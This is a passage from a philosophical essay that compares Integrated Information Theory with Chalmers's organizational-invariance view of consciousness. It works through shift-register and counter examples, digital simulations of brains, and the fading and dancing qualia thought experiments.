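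Hoel's own solution ties consciousness to continual learning. A fixed feed-forward network cannot give the same responses in every experiment as a network that keeps changing its connections, because the changing network eventually learns something and responds differently. This is also why Hoel denies that current language models, whose connections stay fixed in use, are conscious. But a learning system can still have an isomorphic twin. If the global state includes the connection strengths, a relabelled machine goes through the same changes and learns exactly what the original learns. It may be impossible to make that twin feed-forward, but its dependencies can still differ from the original's.

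### Evidence that is not about behavior alone

IIT's supporters accept that an unconscious machine could do everything a conscious one does, but they deny that this leaves the theory without evidence. They plan to test it on human brains, where reports are a good guide, and then apply it to systems whose reports we have no reason to trust. The IIT 4.0 paper predicts high Φ in waking and dreaming, and low Φ in dreamless sleep and under anesthesia. Researchers have used measures of brain complexity inspired by the theory to tell conscious people from unconscious ones. The cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience, and the paper attributes this to its highly modular wiring.

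Kleiner and Hoel object to restricting the evidence to humans. Under that restriction, if the theory predicted that a complex animal felt no pain, we would always have to believe the theory, even if the animal acted as if in pain. They add that substitutions could also arise in humans, because magnetic stimulation might change the internal data in a person's brain while the person's reports stay the same.

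They explain the difficulty by contrasting consciousness with temperature. To test a theory of temperature, physicists measure the motion of molecules and separately read a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. In the usual experiments on consciousness, the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the report, so on this view no instrument responds independently to the experience.

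Even without such an instrument, IIT's supporters could have some evidence. If Φ kept tracking people's reports through sleep, injury and stimulation, and its rivals did not, that would be a reason to believe the theory, including what it implies about systems we cannot test. But this evidence doesn't separate wiring from transitions. Anesthesia and brain damage change both how neurons depend on one another and how the brain's global states succeed one another. A rival theory that counts only the transition diagram could fit the same observations, if someone worked one out. To test wiring separately from transitions, we would need two brains with the same transitions but different wiring, and their reports would be the same.

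No report can show that the three-gate machine experiences something its twin does not, or that their experiences are the same. Hanson and Walker say in their preprint that any extra experience would have no causal consequences for the structure of the transition map. This is true, but only because they chose the twins to have the same map. Even if no test could reveal a difference, they need a further principle to conclude that there is none, for instance that science should never posit differences it cannot test directly. They present invariance as a precise version of Alan Turing's precedent of judging a machine by what it does, which makes it a rule about what theories may include rather than a discovery about the twins. They leave other researchers to decide whether the causes of consciousness lie in particular circuits or in the computations those circuits perform.

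### The consequence for Chalmers's criterion

The demand for invariance affects Chalmers's account as much as IIT. It is compatible with his principle of organizational invariance, but it implies that all systems with the same transition diagram have the same experience, a result he introduced the CSA to avoid. The independence condition would still distinguish the counter from the shift register, but that difference would have no bearing on their experience.

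The watch hand is a harder case for Hanson and Walker than the shift register. It goes through the same ring of eight states as the counter, so any invariant measure must give the two the same value. Such a measure must also give a brain the same value as a dial with one moving part, if the dial has as many settings as the brain has global states and a mechanism turns it according to the brain's transition table. Anyone who cannot believe that such a dial would share the brain's experience has a reason to reject invariance that does not depend on Φ.

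Hanson and Walker could restrict the demand to systems with the same number of two-valued components. Their twins meet that condition, and they stress that the two machines work under the same resource constraints. The restriction would exclude the dial, but it is hard to reconcile with their reason for invariance. If the division of a state into bits is only a choice of code, so is the number of bits, and it should not matter whether a system has three two-valued parts or one part with eight positions. If the number of parts does matter, the parts are more than labels, and Hanson and Walker would have to explain why the number of parts matters to experience while the dependencies among them do not.

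## Whether a computer simulation keeps the dependencies

A dial has too few parts to match a brain's causal organization, but a computer has billions of memory cells, and a programmer can assign some to each neuron. Chalmers thinks a computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron in this way can share the brain's causal organization, while IIT's supporters think it can't. They agree about how computers work but disagree about when one stored value counts as depending on another.

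### Chalmers's case for simulation

Critics such as the philosopher John Searle point out that a computer model of a hurricane isn't a hurricane, and ask why a model of a mind should be a mind. Chalmers replies in the 2012 paper that whether a simulation shares a property with the system it simulates depends on the property. He calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves a system's causal topology. Being a hurricane is not an organizational invariant, because a hurricane has to consist of moving air. Neither is digestion, because metal parts that interacted as a stomach's parts do would not break down food. But if having a mind is an organizational invariant, then a computer simulation with a brain's causal topology has a mind.

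The claim applies to running computers, not to programs, which are only strings of symbols. Chalmers says that the circuits and voltages in a running computer affect each other much as neurons do. He suggests treating a programmable computer as a CSA with adjustable parameters, such as the program symbols on a Turing machine's tape. With different settings, the same machine implements different CSAs. To implement a brain's CSA, the computer needs a separate part for each element of that CSA, and the obvious candidates are the memory locations that store the neurons' states.

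Chalmers's example uses paper instead of computer memory. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Chalmers supposes that the rules simulate a brain, with a symbol on a slip of paper for each neuron. The slips then affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons, although someone has to read and rewrite them. We could get from a brain to this arrangement in small steps. Demons first take over the work of the neurons, then one demon takes over from two neighbors, and so on until a single demon maintains all the interactions. Chalmers calls this demon "a kind of causal facilitator" and attributes the experience to the system as a whole.

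A computer's processor does the same job as the demon. If Chalmers is right about the demon, all the simulated neurons can share one processor without losing the dependencies among them. He also lets the demon memorize the symbols and do all the work in its head, though under his independence condition the demon's memory would still need a separate part for each neuron.

He does not claim that every simulation qualifies. A simulation shares the original's causal topology, he writes, "if appropriately designed".

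### One simulated update

The three-bit shift register is small enough to follow through a whole simulated update. Suppose a simple computer keeps the three bits in memory cells M₁, M₂ and M₃ and has one spare cell. Its processor has an accumulator, which holds the bit it is working on, and an instruction pointer, which moves to the next instruction at each tick of the clock and goes back to the first after the eleventh. The shift register goes from 101 to 011, and the computer gets there as follows:

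| Tick | Instruction | Accumulator | M₁M₂M₃ | Spare cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy M₃ into the accumulator | 1 | 101 | – |
| 2 | Reverse the accumulator | 0 | 101 | – |
| 3 | Combine it with M₂ by "or" | 0 | 101 | – |
| 4 | Combine it with M₁ by "xor" | 1 | 101 | – |
| 5 | Copy the accumulator into the spare cell | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 6 | Copy M₂ into the accumulator | 0 | 101 | 1 |
| 7 | Copy the accumulator into M₁ | 0 | 001 | 1 |
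| 8 | Copy M₃ into the accumulator | 1 | 001 | 1 |
| 9 | Copy the accumulator into M₂ | 1 | 011 | 1 |
| 10 | Copy the spare cell into the accumulator | 1 | 011 | 1 |
| 11 | Copy the accumulator into M₃ | 1 | 011 | 1 |

The program computes the new third bit in the first four ticks. It then stores the new bit in the spare cell, because it still needs the old one at tick 8.

Over the full eleven ticks, the three cells depend on one another exactly as the shift register's bits do, with the same five dependency arrows. If someone changes M₂ to 1 before the first tick, the cells go from 111 to 110, as the register would. The program follows the register's rules from all eight starting states, so every other change to a single cell also has the same result as in the register. The earlier contents of the accumulator and the spare cell make no difference, because the program overwrites both before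 using them.

Over a single tick, no arrow joins any two of M₁, M₂ and M₃. M₁ takes the accumulator's value if the pointer is at instruction 7 and otherwise keeps its own, so its next value depends on itself, the accumulator and the pointer. The same is true of M₂, M₃ and the spare cell, each with its own instruction. The accumulator depends on all four cells, itself and the pointer, while the pointer depends only on itself. With the program fixed, these six parts have 19 dependency arrows in total. M₂ takes two ticks to affect M₁. The influence of M₁ on M₃ starts at tick 4 and arrives at tick 11, and the spare cell stores it in between.

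The cells also match the register only between updates. After tick 7 they hold 001, which is neither the register's old state nor its new one. Changing M₂ at that moment has no effect, because the program has already used the old value and overwrites the cell at tick 9. A mapping from the computer to the shift register therefore has to specify that the pointer is at the first instruction.

The program is also a physical part of the computer. If someone edits instruction 6 to copy M₃ instead of M₂, M₁ will depend on M₃ and the other dependencies will stay the same. So each connection in the original has its own instructions in the computer, even though all the connections share one accumulator.

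A small optimization can give a simulation different dependencies from the system it simulates. Programmers often simulate a shift register by leaving the bits in place and moving a marker that shows which cell comes first. At each update, the program writes the new third bit over the old first bit and moves the marker one cell. The bits stay in the right order relative to the marker, but in any one update a single cell depends on all three, while each of the other two depends only on itself. For that update the cells form a cascade, which the shift register is not. After three updates the marker returns to its starting cell, and the cells again have the same dependencies as the register's bits over three steps. To count this program as an implementation at every update, we would have to treat the values as components that move between cells, as in the second stage that Chalmers proposed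 for pointers but never worked out.

### A computer of 117 gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply IIT to pairs of systems built from simple two-valued units. In each pair, a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its program in memory, simulates the other system with full functional equivalence. They find that the two can be equivalent in function but not in experience, and that this holds whatever the simulated system's function.

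*Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarizes one of the comparisons, between PQRS, a system of four logic gates, and a 117-gate computer that simulates it. PQRS forms a single complex with many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has a φ of 0. Some of its parts, including the memory registers and the clock, have a positive φ_s, but the causal structures they specify are trivial and unrelated to that of PQRS. They would be the same whatever system the computer simulated.

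The computer in the table gives a similar result at the scale of one tick, because each instruction passes information in only one direction. At tick 7, M₁ depends on the accumulator but the accumulator doesn't depend on M₁, and at tick 4 the reverse is true. IIT requires influence in both directions, so the accumulator and the cells never form an integrated group. Including the instruction pointer doesn't change this, because no other part affects it. A program with conditional jumps would let the accumulator affect the pointer, so this argument would no longer be enough for the computer as a whole.

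Loading a new program changes the contents of some memory cells but leaves the gates and wires as they are. This makes it less surprising that the 117-gate computer has the same causal structures whatever it simulates. The fixed wiring doesn't guarantee this result, though, because IIT's measures also depend on the states of the units.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate human behavior, possibly even by simulating the neurons in a brain, without replicating human experience. IIT's supporters expected this before anyone analyzed a complete computer. *Consciousness* (2014) suggests that a computer running a detailed brain simulation would break up into many small complexes with low Φ, existing at the very fast timescale of the computer's clock, because each element of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. *Ascribing Consciousness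 to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch believe even a simulation of every neuron and synapse would experience nothing.

*Consciousness* also compares the simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend the space-time around the computer. Bending space-time depends on mass, which is not an organizational invariant, so Chalmers can accept the example and still deny that consciousness is like gravity in this respect. The calculations on the 117-gate computer are a better argument than the analogy, because they show a structure that the target has and the computer lacks.

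However, this contrast depends on the version of IIT. Under the 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues, PQRS has a φ_s of 0, just as the computer does, if the gates of PQRS are deterministic.

### Dependence through a shared processor

We usually test for a dependency arrow by changing a single component. That fully defines the test when we look one tick ahead, but over eleven ticks we must also decide whether the other components may respond to the change in the meantime.

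If the accumulator is free to change during the update, the three cells have the same five arrows as the shift register. Holding the accumulator at 0 throughout makes all three cells end the update at 0, whatever they held before, so no arrows remain. Statisticians similarly distinguish the total effect of one variable on another from its direct effect with the variables in between held fixed.

Chalmers needs only the total effect, because his definition of causal topology ignores how a system implements its causal connections. His list of harmless changes includes replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. On this view, the processor and program together are an unusually elaborate set of links between memory cells.

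IIT treats everything outside a candidate system as background conditions. If the candidate system consists of M₁, M₂ and M₃, the accumulator belongs to the background and can't carry a change from one cell to another. We could group the accumulator with M₁, for example, in a larger unit, but it couldn't also belong to the units for M₂ and M₃. IIT allows time steps longer than one tick, but lengthening the step to eleven ticks does not by itself turn the three cells into a system whose units affect one another in the way IIT requires.

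Choosing the shortest step would not settle the matter either, because over a short enough step neurons don't affect one another. Chalmers can say that the computer implements one automaton at the scale of a tick and another at that of a simulated update, whereas IIT requires a single scale.

An intermediary between components cannot by itself disqualify the computer. In a hardware shift register, the second bit affects the first through a wire, and holding that wire's voltage fixed removes the effect. Neurons affect one another through synapses, and blocking a synapse has the same result. Critics of simulation therefore need an objection to the particular kind of intermediary the computer uses.

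One possible objection is that all the computer's connections share the accumulator. A broken wire in the hardware register disables one connection, whereas an accumulator stuck at 0 disables every connection. Editing a single instruction in the program can still alter one connection and leave the rest alone, which partly answers the objection. But the computer still has a common point of failure that the register lacks, and its connections have to operate one at a time.

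*From cacophony to hierarchy* gives more weight to this turn-taking. It contrasts the von Neumann architecture, the standard design in which a processor fetches data from a separate memory, with neuromorphic chips that run spiking neural networks. In the standard design, a control mechanism activates the parts in sequence and moves data between them on a fixed schedule. In the neuromorphic chips, each artificial neuron runs continuously on its own timeline, in constant contact with the others, and components called memristors can store data where it is processed. The paper argues that if consciousness requires genuine physical causal integration, an ordinary computer does not provide it. But a CSA specifies only which state follows which, so Chalmers's criterion does not distinguish connections that act simultaneously from those that take turns within one update.

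### Active and passive parts

One could also object that the processor produces all the changes of state in the simulated components. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, starts from functionalism but argues that it needs an integrity requirement, under which the parts that play the functional roles should have a fairly unified existence apart from those roles. One version, causal integration, requires the parts to be active in producing their own changes of state. A firing neuron releases chemicals that directly affect its neighbors, but the activation levels of an artificial neural network on a computer sit in memory until the processor loads them, alters them and stores them again.

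"Passive" may be too strong a word for a memory cell. In static RAM, a common type of memory, a cell that the processor selects lowers the voltage on one of two output wires, depending on the stored bit. M₂ therefore contributes to what happens to M₁, but the processor and the program determine when it acts and on what. A neuron's connections are part of its body or attached to it, so they move with it if we take the neuron as the component. Whether this difference matters depends on whether we count the program as part of the connections between cells or as an outside agent that operates on the cells.

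Shiller also considers a continuity requirement, under which a part must consist of the same materials over time. Ordinary computers often violate it by moving data in memory, and the location of a neural network's activation levels may change even during a single run. A computer with several processors may give each calculation to whichever one is free, so the processor that serves as the intermediary can change from one update to the next.

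Shiller supports both requirements with a thought experiment about a machine called the Brain Transducer. It takes in a frozen human brain, computes the state the brain would have been in a moment later, and builds a new frozen brain in that state from different atoms. It then repeats the process on the new brain. The succession of brains goes through the same states as a living, conscious brain, but Shiller's intuition is that the succession would not be conscious. He compares this to a neural network program that reads old activation levels and writes new ones elsewhere in memory.

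The shift-register program satisfies continuity because it uses the same three cells throughout, but it fails causal integration if stored bits count as passive. It would also fail continuity if a programmer had it write each new state into fresh cells. It is hard to believe that such a minor edit could remove an experience, so continuity is the less convincing of the two requirements for a computer. The Brain Transducer changes too many things at once for us to learn which of them matters. Shiller is ambivalent about most of his proposed requirements, and claims only that it is plausible that the transduced brains would be unconscious even if functionalism is true.

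The sharing of hardware is also a matter of degree. An engineer could give each simulated neuron its own small processor, which reads the neighbors' values and rewrites only its own. Each processor and its memory would form one part, and the parts would affect one another over their own connections. The chip would still be digital and could run on a clock. Other designs could run two neurons on each processor, or a thousand, or all of them on one. Chalmers's merging demons thought experiment moves through such a series toward more sharing. Someone who thinks the fully shared design lacks the original's experience has to explain where in the series the experience changes. IIT provides an answer in principle, because φ_s has a value for each design, but the intuition about passive data provides no threshold for how much sharing is too much.

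In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma respond to Findlay and colleagues with a test for the states themselves. They say that a system intrinsically realizes a computation if it implements the computation and the states in the mapping are real, causally effective distinctions within the system. An arbitrary code imposed by an observer fails this test, and so would flags that merely display a machine's state. The bits in M₁ to M₃ seem to pass it between updates, because a stored 0 differs physically from a stored 1, and swapping one for the other changes what the computer does next.

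Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must name a relevant causal structure that it lacks, but they do not claim that present digital systems have the organization that consciousness needs. Findlay and colleagues name such a structure, an integrated whole in the hardware. Kanai and Ma's test therefore leaves open whether consciousness requires that structure or only the dependencies that the computer reproduces over a full update.

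### What follows for digital systems

If dependence through a shared processor counts, and one step of the comparison is one full simulated update, a conventional computer can have the same organization as the system it simulates. Chalmers's principle then implies that the computer has the same experience as that system when the two are in corresponding states. This argument covers only programs that keep a separate value for every component and respond correctly when someone changes any of those values between updates. It does not cover programs that produce the same behavior by some other method.

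If instead such dependence doesn't count, the computer does not share the original's organization at the level of its stored values, however accurate the simulation is. Chalmers's principle therefore doesn't apply. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* points out that functionalism alone does not straightforwardly imply that digital computers could be conscious if they ran the right programs. But this doesn't imply that the computer lacks the original's experience. Ruling that out takes a further claim about what consciousness requires, such as IIT's.

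Even then, the result would cover only computers whose simulated components share hardware. A digital chip with a separate circuit for each component could still reproduce the dependencies directly, though whether it met IIT's other requirements would depend on its design. *Only what exists can cause* explicitly excludes fully neuromorphic computers and quantum computers from its conclusions.

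## What replacing neurons one at a time can show

Chalmers's conclusions about simulations depend on his principle that systems with the same organization have the same experiences. His main support for it is a pair of thought experiments in which silicon chips replace neurons. He published them in 1995 and used them again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In each experiment, he assumes that the principle is false and derives a result he considers too implausible to accept.

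### Fading and dancing qualia

Suppose that a robot with a silicon brain could share a person's organization but lack qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Chalmers imagines a series of systems that leads from the person to the robot. First, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to its neighbors exactly as the neuron did. Small converters translate between the neighbors' electrical and chemical signals and the chip's digital ones. Once two neighboring neurons have been replaced, a direct digital link can replace the converters between them. In the last system, every neuron has been replaced by a chip. If other brain cells, such as glia, contribute to the processing, the surgeon replaces them too.

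If the person is conscious and the robot is not, experience must end somewhere along the series. It could vanish all at once when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron, but the fundamental laws we know of contain no such jumps. Otherwise it fades. Chalmers gives the name Joe to a system in the middle of the series and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he sees only a pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He is rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe's experiences are as rich as the original person's, in which case the robot's are too.

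This argument requires Joe's judgments to stay the same. John Searle suggested that a patient in Joe's position might realize he was going blind, and want to say so, but hear his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could produce this thought. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done anyway, and Searle presumably doesn't mean that the chips are thinking it. People with blindness denial sincerely claim to see when they probably can't, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

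The fading argument leaves open whether a robot might see blue where a person sees red, since systems in between could see intermediate colors without being badly wrong about anything. Chalmers therefore divides the series into ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must make a difference a person would notice if she experienced both sides of it. He imagines installing the silicon version of the tenth of the brain that changes at that stage beside the neural one, with a switch between them. As the switch is flipped back and forth, her experience of an apple on the desk changes from red to blue and back. Yet she notices nothing, even while looking straight at the apple, because her organization is the same as if nobody had touched the switch.

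Chalmers considers this even less credible than the case of Joe. He adds that if experience depended on what the parts were made of, our own qualia might be dancing all the time, since molecules in the brain change constantly while neurons keep their roles.

Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. It doesn't rule out changes in experience too small to notice, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red. If one system runs much faster than another, the surgeon cannot exchange circuits between them without first adjusting the speed, so the argument doesn't strictly exclude an effect of speed on experience. Chalmers also limits the circuit to 20 or 25 percent of the brain, because if it made up half, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

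### Doubts about the thought experiments

In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) denies that an unnoticed change would be absurd. He sees nothing strange in introspection missing a real difference in experience if exactly the same information passes from the back of the brain to the front. He and Chalmers agree about what the owner of the switch would say and do, but disagree about how far a rational person can be wrong about her own experience. The thought experiment can't settle that disagreement, because Chalmers's answer is one of its premises.

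Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that the philosopher Ned Block makes a similar complaint. Block considers it question-begging to infer that experience can't change from the fact that a replacement has no effect on behavior. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees, but thinks a more basic problem is that no chip does exactly what a neuron does. It may respond a millisecond later or let through a few more ions. Functional sameness is therefore a matter of degree, and small differences will add up as the surgeon replaces more neurons.

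Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to respond within the range that the neuron might have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change through their own activity, so the behavior of a living brain and its copy will diverge over time.

His point is a good objection to anyone who speaks of perfect functional duplicates. Two systems can match exactly as CSAs, but only because the CSA description leaves out differences within each substate, and someone has to show that those differences don't affect experience. The point does less to make fading believable, because even if Joe praises the bright uniforms a few milliseconds late, he is still wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

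The conclusion also doesn't imply that a silicon robot could be conscious, which its critics sometimes overlook. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to have the organization that consciousness requires. In that case no silicon robot would be conscious, but only because none could have the same organization as a brain.

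### What the replacements preserve

At each step, we can pair the new chip with the old neuron and every other neuron with itself. Corresponding states of the chip and the neuron have the same effects, so this pairing is a component-wise isomorphism, and the dependency graph never changes. Composing these isomorphisms gives one between the person and the robot. The argument supports the claim that matching components and dependencies is sufficient for the same experience. It does not directly address a system that matches a brain only in its global transitions.

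The tollbooth counter shows how strict this is. An engineer could replace its three flip-flops one by one with parts made of valves or relays, and she would still have the counter. To get the shift register, she would have to change which bits depend on which. Keeping the same numbering, she would remove the arrows from bit 1 to itself, from bit 1 to bit 2, and from bit 2 to itself. She would also add arrows from bit 2 to bit 1 and from bit 3 to bit 2, and give bit 3 a new rule.

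If she gives the bits their new rules one at a time, the ring of eight states breaks immediately, and it stays broken until she has changed all three:

| Bits with the shift register's rules | What the machine does from 000 |
|---|---|
| Bit 1 | Stays at 000 |
| Bit 2 | Alternates between 000 and 100 |
| Bit 3 | Repeats 000, 101, 011, 111 |
| Bits 1 and 2 | Stays at 000 |
| Bits 1 and 3 | Alternates between 000 and 001 |
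| Bits 2 and 3 | Leaves 000 and then repeats 101, 011, 111, 010 |

But another series does preserve the ring. At each step, the engineer exchanges the codes of two states that differ in a single bit and rewires the machine to suit:

| Codes exchanged | Order of the states | Dependency arrows |
|---|---|---|
| None (the counter) | 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011, 111 | 6 |
| 110 and 111 | 000, 100, 010, 111, 001, 101, 011, 110 | 6 |
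| 111 and 011 | 000, 100, 010, 011, 001, 101, 111, 110 | 9 |
| 110 and 111 | 000, 100, 010, 011, 001, 101, 110, 111 | 9 |
| 100 and 110 | 000, 110, 010, 011, 001, 101, 100, 111 | 5 |

The last machine is the shift register with 0 and 1 swapped in its first and third bits. Each exchange changes only one bit, at two of the eight stages. The code 000 stays at the same stage throughout, so a barrier that lifts at 000 always lifts on time.

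Someone who thinks that only transitions matter could build a fading argument on a series like this. Suppose that a brain's wiring changed in the same gradual way, with every transition preserved and every report unchanged. If experience faded along the way, someone in the middle of the series would again be wrong about their own experience. But Chalmers's reply to Searle, that Joe's untouched neurons left no room for a new thought, does not work here, because the surgeon keeps rewiring the machinery that forms the judgments. If a judgment is a state of the whole system, defined by its transitions and outputs, it survives every step, but if it consists of particular parts affecting one another, it may not.

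### How large a part can be

The dancing argument also raises a difficulty about grain. Chalmers stipulates that the backup circuit has the same organization as the neural circuit, but only its outputs reach the rest of the brain. Suppose the backup is a vast lookup table that gives the same outputs after the same inputs. The rest of the brain carries on as before, and the owner again reports no change. If unnoticed changes in experience are absurd, the wiring inside that tenth of the brain apparently doesn't matter to experience.

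Pelczar goes further in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He uses a version of the dancing qualia argument to conclude that experience depends, as a matter of natural law, only on the states of a brain's input and output elements and on how its outputs depend on its inputs. In humans those elements are the sensory and motor neurons, and on his view whatever lies between them may work in any way. This standard is looser than matching the transition diagram. Pelczar contrasts it with what he calls mainstream functionalism, the common view that the processing in between matters too.

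Chalmers could reply that some of the noticing may happen inside the replaced circuit. A replacement that matches the circuit neuron by neuron preserves any judgments that form there, but a lookup table might not. This reply is reasonable for circuits that help form judgments. It doesn't help with a circuit that only supplies information to the parts of the brain that judge, and one would expect the circuit that controls what color an apple looks to be of this kind.

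If the reply fails, the surgeon could replace each tenth of the brain in turn with a lookup table. The result would match the original brain component by component, but with ten components instead of billions. Anyone who doubts that ten connected tables could be conscious must accept that experience can change or disappear without the person noticing, and then the argument no longer shows that chips preserve experience. The series stops before a single table because circuit size is limited, so it never reaches the dial with one moving part.

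### States defined by their roles

Even if matching parts are sufficient for the same experience, many functionalists would deny that they are necessary. On their functional-role view, a state's role in the system matters, not which parts carry it. Chalmers credits David Armstrong and David Lewis with defining states such as belief and perception by their causal roles, and he accepts such definitions for what the mind does. But he doubts that a role can define what an experience feels like, so he needs the replacement arguments to connect roles to experience.

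Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, object that Putnam's machine tables, which allow only one state at a time, cannot represent a thought and a feeling that jointly affect what a person does. They suggest that a set of communicating automata running in parallel would be a better model. Such a set always has an equivalent single automaton, but Block and Fodor deny that both could be the best description of the same organism. This is close to the distinction Chalmers later drew between a CSA and the corresponding FSA.

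They also argue that a list of states leaves out how mental states are related. Believing P is somehow part of believing both P and Q, but no entry in a machine table is part of another. Machine tables are also too strict about what counts as the same state. If one person says "damn" on stubbing a toe and another says "darn", their pains would have to be different table states. The difference then spreads, because a table state's identity depends on the states that follow it. If each automaton can get from any of its states to any other, two automata must share either all their states or none.

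These objections show that a functional-role theory needs several states at once, and so some structure within the global state, but not that each state needs its own physical part. Block and Fodor allow that mental states may correspond to what they call computational states, which include anything we can define from a machine's inputs, outputs and table states. Their examples include having just run through 372 table states, a condition that no single part of the machine has to record.

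On the ring of eight, "first bit on" and "second bit on" are overlapping sets of four global states. The counter is in both sets at 110, and together they make the third bit flip. The shift register is in the corresponding sets at 101, and at the next step it enters the set that stands for "third bit on". If roles are only patterns of this kind, the shift register has something that fills every role in the counter, although no single bit of the register holds any of the three values.

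The way brains work gives some reason not to require a separate region for every mental state. Chalmers points out that in many neural networks, patterns of activity over many units carry the content, and single units may carry none. Two beliefs could then share all their neurons. His criterion can allow for this because its components are the units, not the beliefs.

One of Pelczar's examples also separates a role from the physical state that fills it. Suppose a part of the brain, X, is in one state when a person believes something and in another when she believes the opposite. A surgeon switches X to its other state and alters its connections so that the rest of her brain works as before. Pelczar holds that her belief has not changed. If the new connections just treat each state of X as the old ones treated the other, Chalmers's criterion gives the same answer, because swapping the two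 substates of one component is a component-wise isomorphism.

### Which dependencies to compare

One possible standard of sameness compares the dependencies among functional states. Two minds match if they have the same beliefs, sensations and desires, related in the same ways, wherever these are in the brain. The best argument for it is that people's brains differ so much. Block and Fodor mention that after early brain damage, right-handed people may develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left. It would be strange if using different tissue kept them from thinking the same thoughts as other people. Under this standard, a mind can also count as the same after its brain has lost one neuron.

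The main difficulty is saying which sets of global states count as functional states. If any set will do, the shift register has all the counter's states, and so does the watch hand. We could require that each state can be changed without changing the others, always by the same physical means. The shift register fails this test for the counter's first bit, because which of its bits we have to change depends on its current state. But human beliefs might fail the test too. If beliefs share neurons, the physical change that removes one belief may depend on what else the person believes.

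A standard based on physical parts avoids this problem. We can find out which parts affect which by changing them one at a time, without first deciding what counts as a belief. It is also the standard the replacement arguments support, at least as a sufficient condition. But we still have to choose how to divide each system into parts. The standard is too easy to meet if a match under any one division is enough, because we could treat each system as a single part and compare only the transition diagrams. If two systems had to match under every division, down to the molecules, hardly anything but a physical duplicate would qualify.

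Chalmers avoids choosing by accepting that one system may have several minds. *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* argues that this possibility counts against the claim that the right computational structure is sufficient for a mind, partly because it creates problems about knowledge. For instance, nobody could be confident from her own case that her brain had only one mind.

Choosing one privileged grain would remove the surplus minds and give every comparison a definite answer. IIT does this by selecting the units, borders and time step with the highest φ_s. Without such a formula, neurons are the obvious choice, but they may not be enough. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on both synaptic connections and large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain. He describes an experiment in which fruit flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies normally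 prefer larger objects, but after the experimenters stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, rhythms in the flies' brains synchronized with its flicker. If such rhythms matter to experience, a chip that reproduces only a neuron's signals across its synapses could leave out some of the relevant dependencies.

The main difficulty with a privileged grain is finding evidence for it. The replacement arguments don't identify one, because a surgeon could replace molecules, neurons or whole regions and hear the same reports. They also count against any grain finer than the parts the surgeon replaces. If the relevant dependencies lie inside neurons, chips with different interiors could change a patient's experience without changing anything the patient says or notices. IIT's supporters therefore have to accept that qualia could fade or dance. They can accept this consistently,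 because they already deny that reports are a reliable guide to experience in machines.
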